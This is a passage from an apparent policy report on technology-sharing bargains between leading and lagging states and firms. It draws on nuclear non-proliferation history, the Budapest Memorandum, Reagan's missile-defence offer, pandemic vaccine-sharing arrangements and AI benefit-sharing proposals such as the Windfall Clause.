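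The example assumes that losing the race reduces a side's payoff by 4 per period. If losing reduces it by only 1, the bargain fails whatever the gap between the two sides. The laggard would accept the bargain however close it was to the leader, but the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no bargain is possible, whatever the gap or the stakes.

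With other numbers, the workable range is wider than a single discovery, but a government would still struggle to tell whether its rival was inside it, especially since there is no agreed way to count discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date.

### Cheating, and what the model leaves out

Either side might cheat. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. But the laggard can't make much use of a secret discovery without revealing its research, and an accident would also expose it. If transformative AI is many periods off, or accidents are frequent or costly, secret research is not worthwhile for the laggard and the bargain holds. Otherwise the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would refuse to share.

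In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to hand over one discovery on each of a series of fixed dates. This can also work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left that the laggard lacks. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the bargain collapses even though both sides have kept it. Neither version covers the case where neither state can monitor the other, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

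The model also assumes that a laggard can restart at full speed after years without research. In reality, its best scientists might have emigrated or changed fields by then. The laggard's threat to restart, which sustains the bargain, would then weaken even if the gap in knowledge stayed the same. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a real agreement could let the laggard do research in related areas, which would help keep its scientists in practice.

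More importantly for the commitment problem, the game ends when one state gets transformative AI. The laggard accepts that it will lose and gets no promise about how the winner will behave. It also cannot attack or sabotage the leader. The bargain can make the race less dangerous, but it does not remove the fear of future demands that leads to war in Fearon's model. If losing meant subjugation, a laggard would accept the bargain only if it had very little chance of winning.

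A leader may also hold back without offering its rival anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a dangerous technology. In one pattern of play, the leader advances a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the rival races the whole time. The leader's restraint reduces the risk of an accident but gives the rival no reason to slow down.

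### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States shared nuclear technology before it had a general promise of restraint in return. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the secret of atomic weapons was no longer America's alone. By then, according to a history from the University of Reading, the Soviet Union had exploded a thermonuclear weapon. Eisenhower's programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The United States declassified much information and supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. The recipients promised to use what they received peacefully, but most remained free to build bombs by other means.

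By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a new treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Some of them could have built a bomb within a few years, and they wanted guaranteed access to civilian technology in exchange for giving up that option. The superpowers revised the draft, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968.

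Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA inspections. Article IV gives every party a right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

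Stafford and Trager regard the treaty as an example of their bargain. The superpowers were willing to share because several countries were close to the bomb, and most of the others were far enough away to prefer help with nuclear energy. The historian Dane Swango disagrees, arguing that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of civilian technology. Both claims can be true, but if Swango is right, a state had less to gain by joining in 1968 than the treaty's text suggests.

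That changed after 1974, when most of the main suppliers began to require such commitments. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this condition persuaded some states to join. In 2008, however, the suppliers made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India got civilian trade without giving up its bombs, which made membership look less valuable to the states that had forgone nuclear weapons to join.

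### What each side received

States without the bomb have mostly kept their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one. The exceptions include Iraq and Libya, which ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a large increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are nine today, though about 40 countries have the means to build a bomb. American and Soviet alliances also helped limit the number, because a country under another's protection has less need for its own weapons.

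The suppliers delivered reactors, fuel, training and medical isotopes. But they grew reluctant to export plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel, since these can also make material for bombs. Some recipients considered this a breach of Article IV. They also complained of interrupted fuel supplies, which later led to proposals for international fuel banks.

The nuclear powers have done least under Article VI. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the five recognised nuclear powers have never negotiated a plan to give up their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

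The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons a way to press for more. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for a list of disarmament goals, regular reviews and a resolution calling for a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. A country can still withdraw on three months' notice, but doing so may bring sanctions or an attack. As a group, members gave up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on progress on disarmament. A country that is behind in a new technology gives up leverage in a similar way if it lets the leader get further ahead in return for later payments.

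In May 2026 the latest review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said several parts of the draft were in dispute, but an important one was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Negotiators had already removed expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START.

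Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. But the quarrel over Iran was also about the bargain itself. Many delegations wanted to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, while Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed plants it had opened to inspectors. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which make up the whole bargain. The treaty can probably survive more such failures, because it remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a text and most members do not want to build a bomb, but it is less clear that anyone would sign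 it today.

### Did civilian help spread weapons?

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit inspectors to the reactor. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to coordinate their export rules.

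The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Civilian projects gave them trained people, equipment and materials that they could also use for weapons. Christoph Bluth and three other scholars challenged his conclusions in *International Security* in 2010, and he replied in the same issue.

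It is hard to tell which way the causation runs. A country that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so it might appear in Fuhrmann's data as having received help and then sought weapons. The kind of help matters too. Matthew Kroenig, another contributor to the exchange, had found in separate work that countries were more likely to get the bomb if they received especially sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment. Most countries that received ordinary research reactors never built weapons.

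Fuhrmann also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. This may be partly because countries with no interest in a bomb were the most willing to join. Still, civilian help seems most dangerous when it comes without a general promise of restraint and inspections to check it, as it did to India. The help can then bring the recipient closer to a bomb, while the supplier can withhold only future help.

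### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Civilian technology does not protect a country from attack, so a state that gives up weapons may ask for promises of security as well. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for the dismantling. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium.

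Each side could see whether the other was delivering and could stop if the other stopped, and they completed the exchange. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Stafford and Trager consider civilian nuclear assistance one of the important reasons Ukraine gave them up.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if an attacker used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and to consult if questions arose about the other commitments. American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances" in English, because "guarantee" might have implied a duty to fight.

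In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and declined to join the consultations Ukraine called for. In 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain gave Ukraine weapons and money but did not send troops to fight, and the memorandum had not obliged them to.

In the fuel exchange, each side had to trust the other for a few months at a time, but the security promises had to last indefinitely. After 1996, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold if a signatory broke its promise. The cash payments in the model had the same weakness, and in Ukraine's case the country providing the compensation was also the most likely attacker.

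This does not mean that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. It would have had to gain control of them and replace ageing parts while its economy was collapsing. The United States and Europe would have isolated it, and Russia might have attacked sooner. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that a Ukrainian deterrent was nevertheless the best protection against Russia, and Russia's later invasions have strengthened his argument. But the realistic alternative in 1994 may have been a promise with stronger backing, such as a larger Ukrainian army with Western equipment.

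Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, without a formal defence guarantee. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebellion that overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. North Korea had its own reasons for saying so, but Libya's experience will make it harder for any leading state to persuade the next laggard that restraint is safe.

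### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and then use its defences to stop whatever Soviet missiles survived. At a summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles within ten years. Each could then deploy defences, and the United States would share its own. Reagan compared these defences to the gas masks that armies kept after governments had banned poison gas.

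Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share missile defence seriously. He said the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even machinery for dairies, so sharing missile defence would be "a second American revolution". Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to laboratories for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

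Reagan seems to have meant what he said. But he was due to leave office in January 1989, years before there could be anything to share. His successor and Congress would have had to keep the promise, and American export controls suggested they wouldn't.

The order of the exchange made the problem worse. The Soviet Union would have dismantled its missiles, the best means of overwhelming a shield, before it received a shield of its own. Reagan had no finished part of the system to hand over while the Soviets disarmed, and the programme never produced the shield he had described. If the Americans had failed to deliver, the Soviets would have had to rebuild their missiles while the United States was already deploying defences.

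It is also unclear what the United States could safely have shared. A country that knows how a defence works can look for ways to defeat it, so full disclosure might have made the shield useless. Reagan could instead have offered to exchange warning data from satellites and radars, which would have shown each side that the other had not launched an attack. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share such data, but they never opened it.

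### What a leader in AI could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leader could offer into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money from profits or taxes. It mentions a "grand bargain" modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which a group of countries would share AI among themselves, develop it safely and keep high-risk models away from non-members.

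The nuclear bargain depended on a fairly clear technical boundary between power reactors, which a supplier could export, and enrichment plants, which it could withhold. AI has no boundary this clear, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone alter a virus. Before sharing anything, a leader therefore has to consider how it would affect the laggard's ability to race and whether the leader could take it back.

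| What the leader shares | Can the leader stop or reverse it? | Effect on the laggard's ability to race |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop paying | Small, unless the laggard spends it on research |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Small, unless the laggard uses the answers to train a copy |
| Computing time in the cloud | Yes, at once | Moderate, while it lasts |
| Chips | Hardly, after delivery | Large |
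| Training for researchers | No | Large, but slow |
| Methods of building models | No | Large and immediate |
| Methods of making and checking safe models | No | Usually small, though some also improve performance |

The first two are the easiest for a leader to offer, but they do little to make its promise credible. A country that only uses the leader's model loses any chance of catching up as the leader advances, and the leader can cut off access just as it could stop cash payments. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around the shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

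Sharing chips and methods would preserve the laggard's threat, but these are what a leader most wants to withhold. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China for this reason. As a compromise, the leader could release the methods behind a two-year-old model, for example. That would keep the gap constant, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but it is acceptable only if the older model is harmless, which becomes less likely as models improve.

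Sharing technology can also start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe in which technology narrows the gap enough to tempt a laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing the winnings would avoid this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates that if the winner gave up a large enough part of the prize, being first would no longer be worth the danger of hurrying. But the winner would have to give up that part after it had won, when it could use its decisive advantage to refuse.

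Safety research looks easier to share, because everyone gains if a rival's system does not fail. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic methods of securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. More complex methods are harder to share because scientists have to work closely together and may reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) therefore assesses areas of safety research by whether cooperation would advance capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Ways of verifying an agreement seem a good place to start, since both sides need to understand them to trust the results.

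Dennis and colleagues also suggest sharing AI that defends against cyberattacks or detects disease outbreaks. They point out that the United States already gives China data on satellite positions to prevent collisions. China can use these warnings without trusting American promises about the future. But the United States would gain little by threatening to withhold such help, because a collision would create debris that endangers its own satellites too.

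The leader in AI has something to offer the governments whose restraint it would most want, though some critics think the market will spread AI without any bargain. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but their developers excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes knowledge leaking from the leader to the follower for as long as the follower is behind. The more a follower expects to learn this way, the less it will give up for an official share.

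Most proposals for sharing AI are meant to help low- and middle-income countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits spread. Few poorer countries could enter the race, so in Stafford and Trager's model a leader would have little reason to share technology in return for their restraint. The leader might still want their diplomatic support or their help in enforcing chip controls. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the leader could use the benefits to pressure these countries into policies they would otherwise reject.

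The United States has a strategic reason to offer China a bargain because China could race to develop AI, but Dennis and colleagues expect sharing with a competitor to raise greater political and security problems. China also competes with the United States to supply AI to other countries, so a country that breaks its promise to one of them may be able to buy from the other. After 1974, by contrast, both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so a country that lost one side's help could not count on getting it from the other.

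## Sharing agreements for viruses and vaccines

Countries too poor to join a technological race sometimes control something that the leaders need. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a deadly strain of bird flu, to the World Health Organization (WHO). It wanted better access to the vaccines that foreign companies made from such samples.

### Indonesia's refusal

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories run through WHO without asking for anything in return. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, and companies used the samples to make vaccines. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia acted after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also acknowledged attempts to patent modified versions of shared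 samples without the consent of the countries they came from. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably buy most of the limited supply, so Indonesia could have helped to create a vaccine that its own people could not get.

Indonesia had leverage because H5N1 had hit it hard, and without its samples scientists could not properly track the virus or keep tests and vaccines up to date. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build up vaccine manufacturing and a stockpile. In May the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, asked the director-general to propose a fairer system. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying disagreement remained.

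Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the viruses, drawing on a treaty that gives countries control over their biological resources. Fidler thinks the treaty is a poor basis for the claim, since it protects plants and animals that people have conserved, whereas Indonesia wanted to get rid of the virus. But he finds that no treaty then in force required Indonesia to send samples. The United States argued that new health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, would require Indonesia to share them, although the regulations mention only "public health information". Withholding samples was a dangerous tactic whether or not it was legal. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, Indonesians would have been among the first to die, and the rest of the world would have had less warning.

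The talks were still going on in 2009 when a different flu strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance. In September the United States offered a tenth of its supply to other countries, but in October, with vaccine scarce at home, it said Americans at high risk would be vaccinated first. WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly in 2010, after the worst had passed. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how the pandemic revived the fears behind Indonesia's refusal.

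### The influenza contracts

In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries continue to send flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's laboratory network, and a company that wants them must sign a contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. WHO may negotiate a different percentage, between 5 and 20. They can also donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, on fair terms or royalty-free.

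Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, count 17 WHO contracts with companies that would make about 87 per cent of the world's pandemic flu vaccine. The contracts cover about 11 per cent of expected world output. A company that has promised a tenth of its output must hand over 10 of every 100 doses as it makes them, so WHO does not have to wait until richer customers have been supplied. Because the commitment is a percentage, WHO also receives more doses if companies make more.

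In the best case, this would give WHO about 940 million doses in the first year. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* expects that most people would need two doses of an H5N1 vaccine, so these would protect about 470 million people, or 6 per cent of the world's population. In its moderate case, the world makes half as much vaccine, and WHO's share would protect about 235 million people. That might cover little more than health workers and the people at greatest risk in poorer countries.

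No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. But they have made annual payments under the framework, which together are meant to equal half of the network's running costs. WHO has collected over $350 million and used it to prepare 86 countries for a pandemic, for example by training the officials who license vaccines. Forty-seven of the 48 countries that received help with licensing later licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine.

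Rawlings and colleagues, who work for WHO, argue that a flu pandemic would have produced a fairer response than COVID-19 did. They also identify the contracts' main weakness, which is that a company's deliveries remain subject to the export rules of the country where it makes the vaccine. The governments that adopted the framework did not sign the contracts and could keep the doses at home.

### COVAX

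COVID-19 was a new disease, and no such contracts existed for it. In April 2020 WHO and its partners began to set up COVAX, a scheme for countries to pool money to buy vaccines and share them. It aimed to have 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the people in each participating country.

Rich countries joined COVAX but also bought vaccine for themselves. In July 2020 Britain ordered 30 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, which were developing a vaccine together. By early September the companies had finished exploratory talks with the European Commission about 200 million more. The United States had also paid several companies to develop vaccines or expand production, and had secured early doses in return. COVAX took longer to raise money, and it did not sign a contract with the vaccine maker Moderna until May 2021.

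| Date | COVAX's plan | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Almost 100 million | About 38 million by 8 April |
| September 2021 | Forecast for the end of the year cut from 2 billion to about 1.4 billion | About 240 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion originally | Under 1 billion; the billionth arrived on 15 January 2022 |
| End of 2023 | COVAX closes | Nearly 2 billion |

In 2020, before trials had shown that the AstraZeneca vaccine worked, COVAX arranged to buy hundreds of millions of doses, many of them from the Serum Institute of India. COVAX's backers also gave the Serum Institute money to expand production. But in March 2021, as infections rose in India, the government held back exports, and the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November.

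Other governments restricted exports too. When AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than the European Union expected, the EU began requiring permission for vaccine exports, and in March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

A year after vaccines became available, only 4 per cent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. One modelling study cited by Rawlings and colleagues estimated that equal sharing would have reduced infections in the first six months by about 26 per cent in low-income countries and 15 per cent in rich ones. If that is right, rich countries also harmed themselves by buying so much of the early supply. But a government would have found it hard to explain to voters why it had given up doses while its own hospitals were full.

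### Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents

Moderna (2020) made a different kind of promise on 8 October, about five weeks before it announced that its vaccine worked. While the pandemic continued, Moderna would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it, and it asked those companies for nothing in return. It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic.

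The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected the same day, in *Moderna's decision not to enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020), that other manufacturers would need know-how and technology as well as permission to use the patents. By February 2022, scientists at Afrigen, a South African company, had copied Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory without its help, but they still had to test their version and learn to make it in quantity.

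Moderna (2022) changed the promise on 7 March, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries. This was better for those countries than the original promise because it had no end date. In countries not on the list, including South Africa and Brazil, Moderna expected other companies to respect its patents, saying that a shortage of vaccine no longer kept people from getting it.

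Starting in August 2022, Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and several European countries. The two companies argued that Moderna's promise not to enforce its patents during the pandemic had protected them until May 2023, when WHO declared the emergency over. In the High Court of Justice's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), an English judge noted that the companies had agreed to supply Britain before Moderna made the promise, and that they did not claim to have relied on it. He decided that they had "non-contractual consent" to use the patents only until 7 March 2022, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna takes first win in UK trials with Pfizer and BioNTech*.

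The announcement had ended with a standard warning to investors that its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge took this to mean that Moderna could change its mind. Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, thinks the judge gave the warning too much weight, since it exists to protect companies from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. Contreras also fears that companies may now withdraw other patent pledges that industries from telecommunications to agriculture depend on. But the judge seemed to accept that Moderna might have been bound if its rivals had relied on the promise and been harmed as a result. A small company that had built a factory because of the promise might therefore have had a stronger case than Pfizer.

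In August 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the validity of the patent at issue, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). A German court also found that Pfizer and BioNTech had infringed a Moderna patent, but the American patent office rejected claims in two other Moderna patents. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* noted that an American court might still have to decide whether the promise amounted to an implied licence. In February 2026 BioNTech sued Moderna over its newer vaccine, one of several disputes described in BioInsights' *A return to normalcy*.

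Moderna kept its promise for the first 17 months, when vaccine was scarcest, and in the English case it sought no damages for that period. The promise therefore had some value, but other companies could not base their plans on it because Moderna could decide when it ended.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the flu bargain to other diseases. Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets up a system in which countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of these products as it made them. It would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at an affordable price.

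If a company made a billion doses, WHO would receive 100 million free and could expect to buy up to another 100 million. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objected in April 2025 that only the donated 10 per cent was guaranteed, because the amount for sale would depend on each manufacturer's nature and capacity.

The agreement would bind only governments that ratify it. A company would be bound only if it signed a contract with WHO, and the main text leaves the system's detailed terms, including companies' incentives to sign, to an annex. The United States will not be bound, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*, but American companies could still sign contracts, as some have for flu.

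Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex. They had planned to finish by May 2026 but extended the deadline by a year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). All parts of the sharing system are to start at the same time, which protects countries that supply viruses from having to share them before the companies' commitments are in place.

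The main dispute is over what users must agree to before they get a virus or its genetic sequence. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that regional groups of developing countries asked for standard contracts that September. The African group wants manufacturers to sign before they can see the data. Indonesia, speaking for another alliance, said that what suppliers get in return should be "just as clear and agreed beforehand" as the terms of access. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the "transactional approach".

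According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries also want people to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. WHO might then never learn which companies had used a sequence, so it couldn't ask them for a share of the vaccine. The best argument for open access is speed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and American government scientists had settled the design of Moderna's vaccine. If they had needed to negotiate for weeks before using the sequence, many more people could have died.

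In October, negotiators still had to define which pathogens the system would cover and decide whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators plan three more sessions between January and March, and say they have made progress on sharing benefits within a legally binding system (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

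### Do early exchanges bind better than goodwill?

One explanation for this record is that holders keep their promises when they sign a contract before the breakthrough in exchange for something they need. Early promises do cost less. Suppose a company estimates a one-in-twenty chance that it will make a pandemic vaccine in the next few years, and that giving away a tenth of the doses would cost $200 million. Signing now costs the company $10 million on average, which may be a reasonable price for early access to a virus. Once the pandemic has begun and the company has a vaccine, the same promise costs the full $200 million, and the company no longer needs the virus. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise part of any enormous future profits, relies on the same difference in cost.

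A company may break a promise to share its technology even if it had little to lose when it made the promise. Before it knew its vaccine worked, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents, but it later withdrew that promise in richer countries. The promise had given other companies permission to use the patents, but Moderna had no contract with them. A flu vaccine maker, by contrast, gets virus samples in return for its promise, so WHO has a contract it can enforce.

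The company may also need more samples later, because flu viruses keep changing. This gives it a reason to keep its word, much as the laggard's threat to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep sharing in Stafford and Trager's model. But the framework does not cover seasonal flu viruses, which manufacturers need every year, so the contracts do not let WHO threaten to withhold them.

COVAX is the hardest case for the explanation. Its deal with the Serum Institute came before the breakthrough and gave the company money it could use to expand, but the Indian government still blocked the doses from leaving the country. COVAX could not retaliate against India and had nothing to offer that India needed more than vaccines. An early exchange with a company can fail if the company's government is free to stop deliveries.

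Rich countries' advance purchases mostly held, perhaps because the contracts were made early. But those governments could also sue, restrict exports or refuse future business, and this power may have mattered as much as the timing. The European Union did sue AstraZeneca, and the two sides settled in September 2021. There are too few cases to separate the effect of early contracts from that of the buyers' power.

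The influenza contracts could fail for the same reason as COVAX's. Companies have accepted a duty under them and paid for preparations, but in a severe pandemic each producing country would have to let scarce vaccine be exported while its own people were dying. The Pandemic Agreement says only that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, and should not create unnecessary barriers. A government could plausibly claim that an export ban met that standard.

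### Inputs that others can withhold

A supplier has leverage only while the other side cannot get the input elsewhere. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves, and the negotiations with Brazil became pointless, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. A published genetic sequence gives its supplier even less leverage, because anyone can copy it and some vaccine makers no longer need the virus itself.

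Developers of other technologies also depend on things that outsiders control. A satellite internet company needs permission to use radio frequencies in each country it serves. AI developers need electricity, data centre sites and advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build the machines used to make those chips. They also need customers, and the governments of large markets can set conditions for selling there.

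A country with cheap electricity could let an AI company build a data centre in return for, say, 10 per cent of its computing time for local hospitals and universities. Like the flu contracts, this would give the country a share of the company's output as it was produced. The country could also cut off the electricity if the company broke its promise, although the company might move its work elsewhere. Training data would give the country less leverage, because the company could keep using any data it had copied.

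The country would do best to ask before the company had built data centres in several other places. The company's home government could also forbid the service or the export of chips, so a contract with the company alone would leave the country exposed to the kind of government decision that stopped COVAX's vaccines from leaving India.

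## Sharing pledges by AI companies

Several AI developers have made sharing pledges, which are advance promises to give others part of a technology, its products or its profits. They have also promised to help rivals, to admit outside evaluators and to stop work they could not make safe. In most cases the developers got nothing specific in return, so outsiders have nothing to withhold if the developers change their minds.

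The strength of a pledge depends on who can sue, who can change the terms, what triggers the duty to pay, and what a court would order. Suppose a baker promises the town hospital a tenth of her profits. If she says so in a newspaper interview, the hospital probably can't sue her, and she can change her mind. If she signs a contract, the hospital can sue, and she needs its consent to change the terms. But she could still avoid owing anything by paying herself such a large salary that the bakery never makes a profit. Or she could sell the bakery, knowing that a court would make her pay only what the hospital could prove it had lost.

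### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign contracts in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits become enormous. A company would owe the money to a "distributor", a body that would spend it for the general good. As the other party to the contract, the distributor could sue if the company failed to pay.

The trigger is the company's profit before tax as a share of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed sum would be less suitable, because a profit that looks extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration:

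| Profits as a share of world output | Share the company gives away within this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the company makes a profit of $2 trillion, or 2 per cent of that output. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $1 trillion, which is $200 billion. The total is $209 billion, or 0.209 per cent of world output and just over a tenth of the company's profits.

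At half that profit, the company would owe only the $9 billion. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06 per cent of world output and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company, Saudi Aramco, that had exceeded the lowest bracket. They included the small payments at lower profit levels partly for legal reasons, because a company that has been paying for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound.

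American company directors must act in the interests of the company, so shareholders might object to giving away the large sums a windfall clause would require. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, courts let directors make charitable gifts if they are reasonable. The courts take guidance from federal tax law, which let companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of taxable income. A payment under the clause could be well above that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually earned him over $5 billion. The options were a reasonable reward in 2005 because they could have ended up worth very little.

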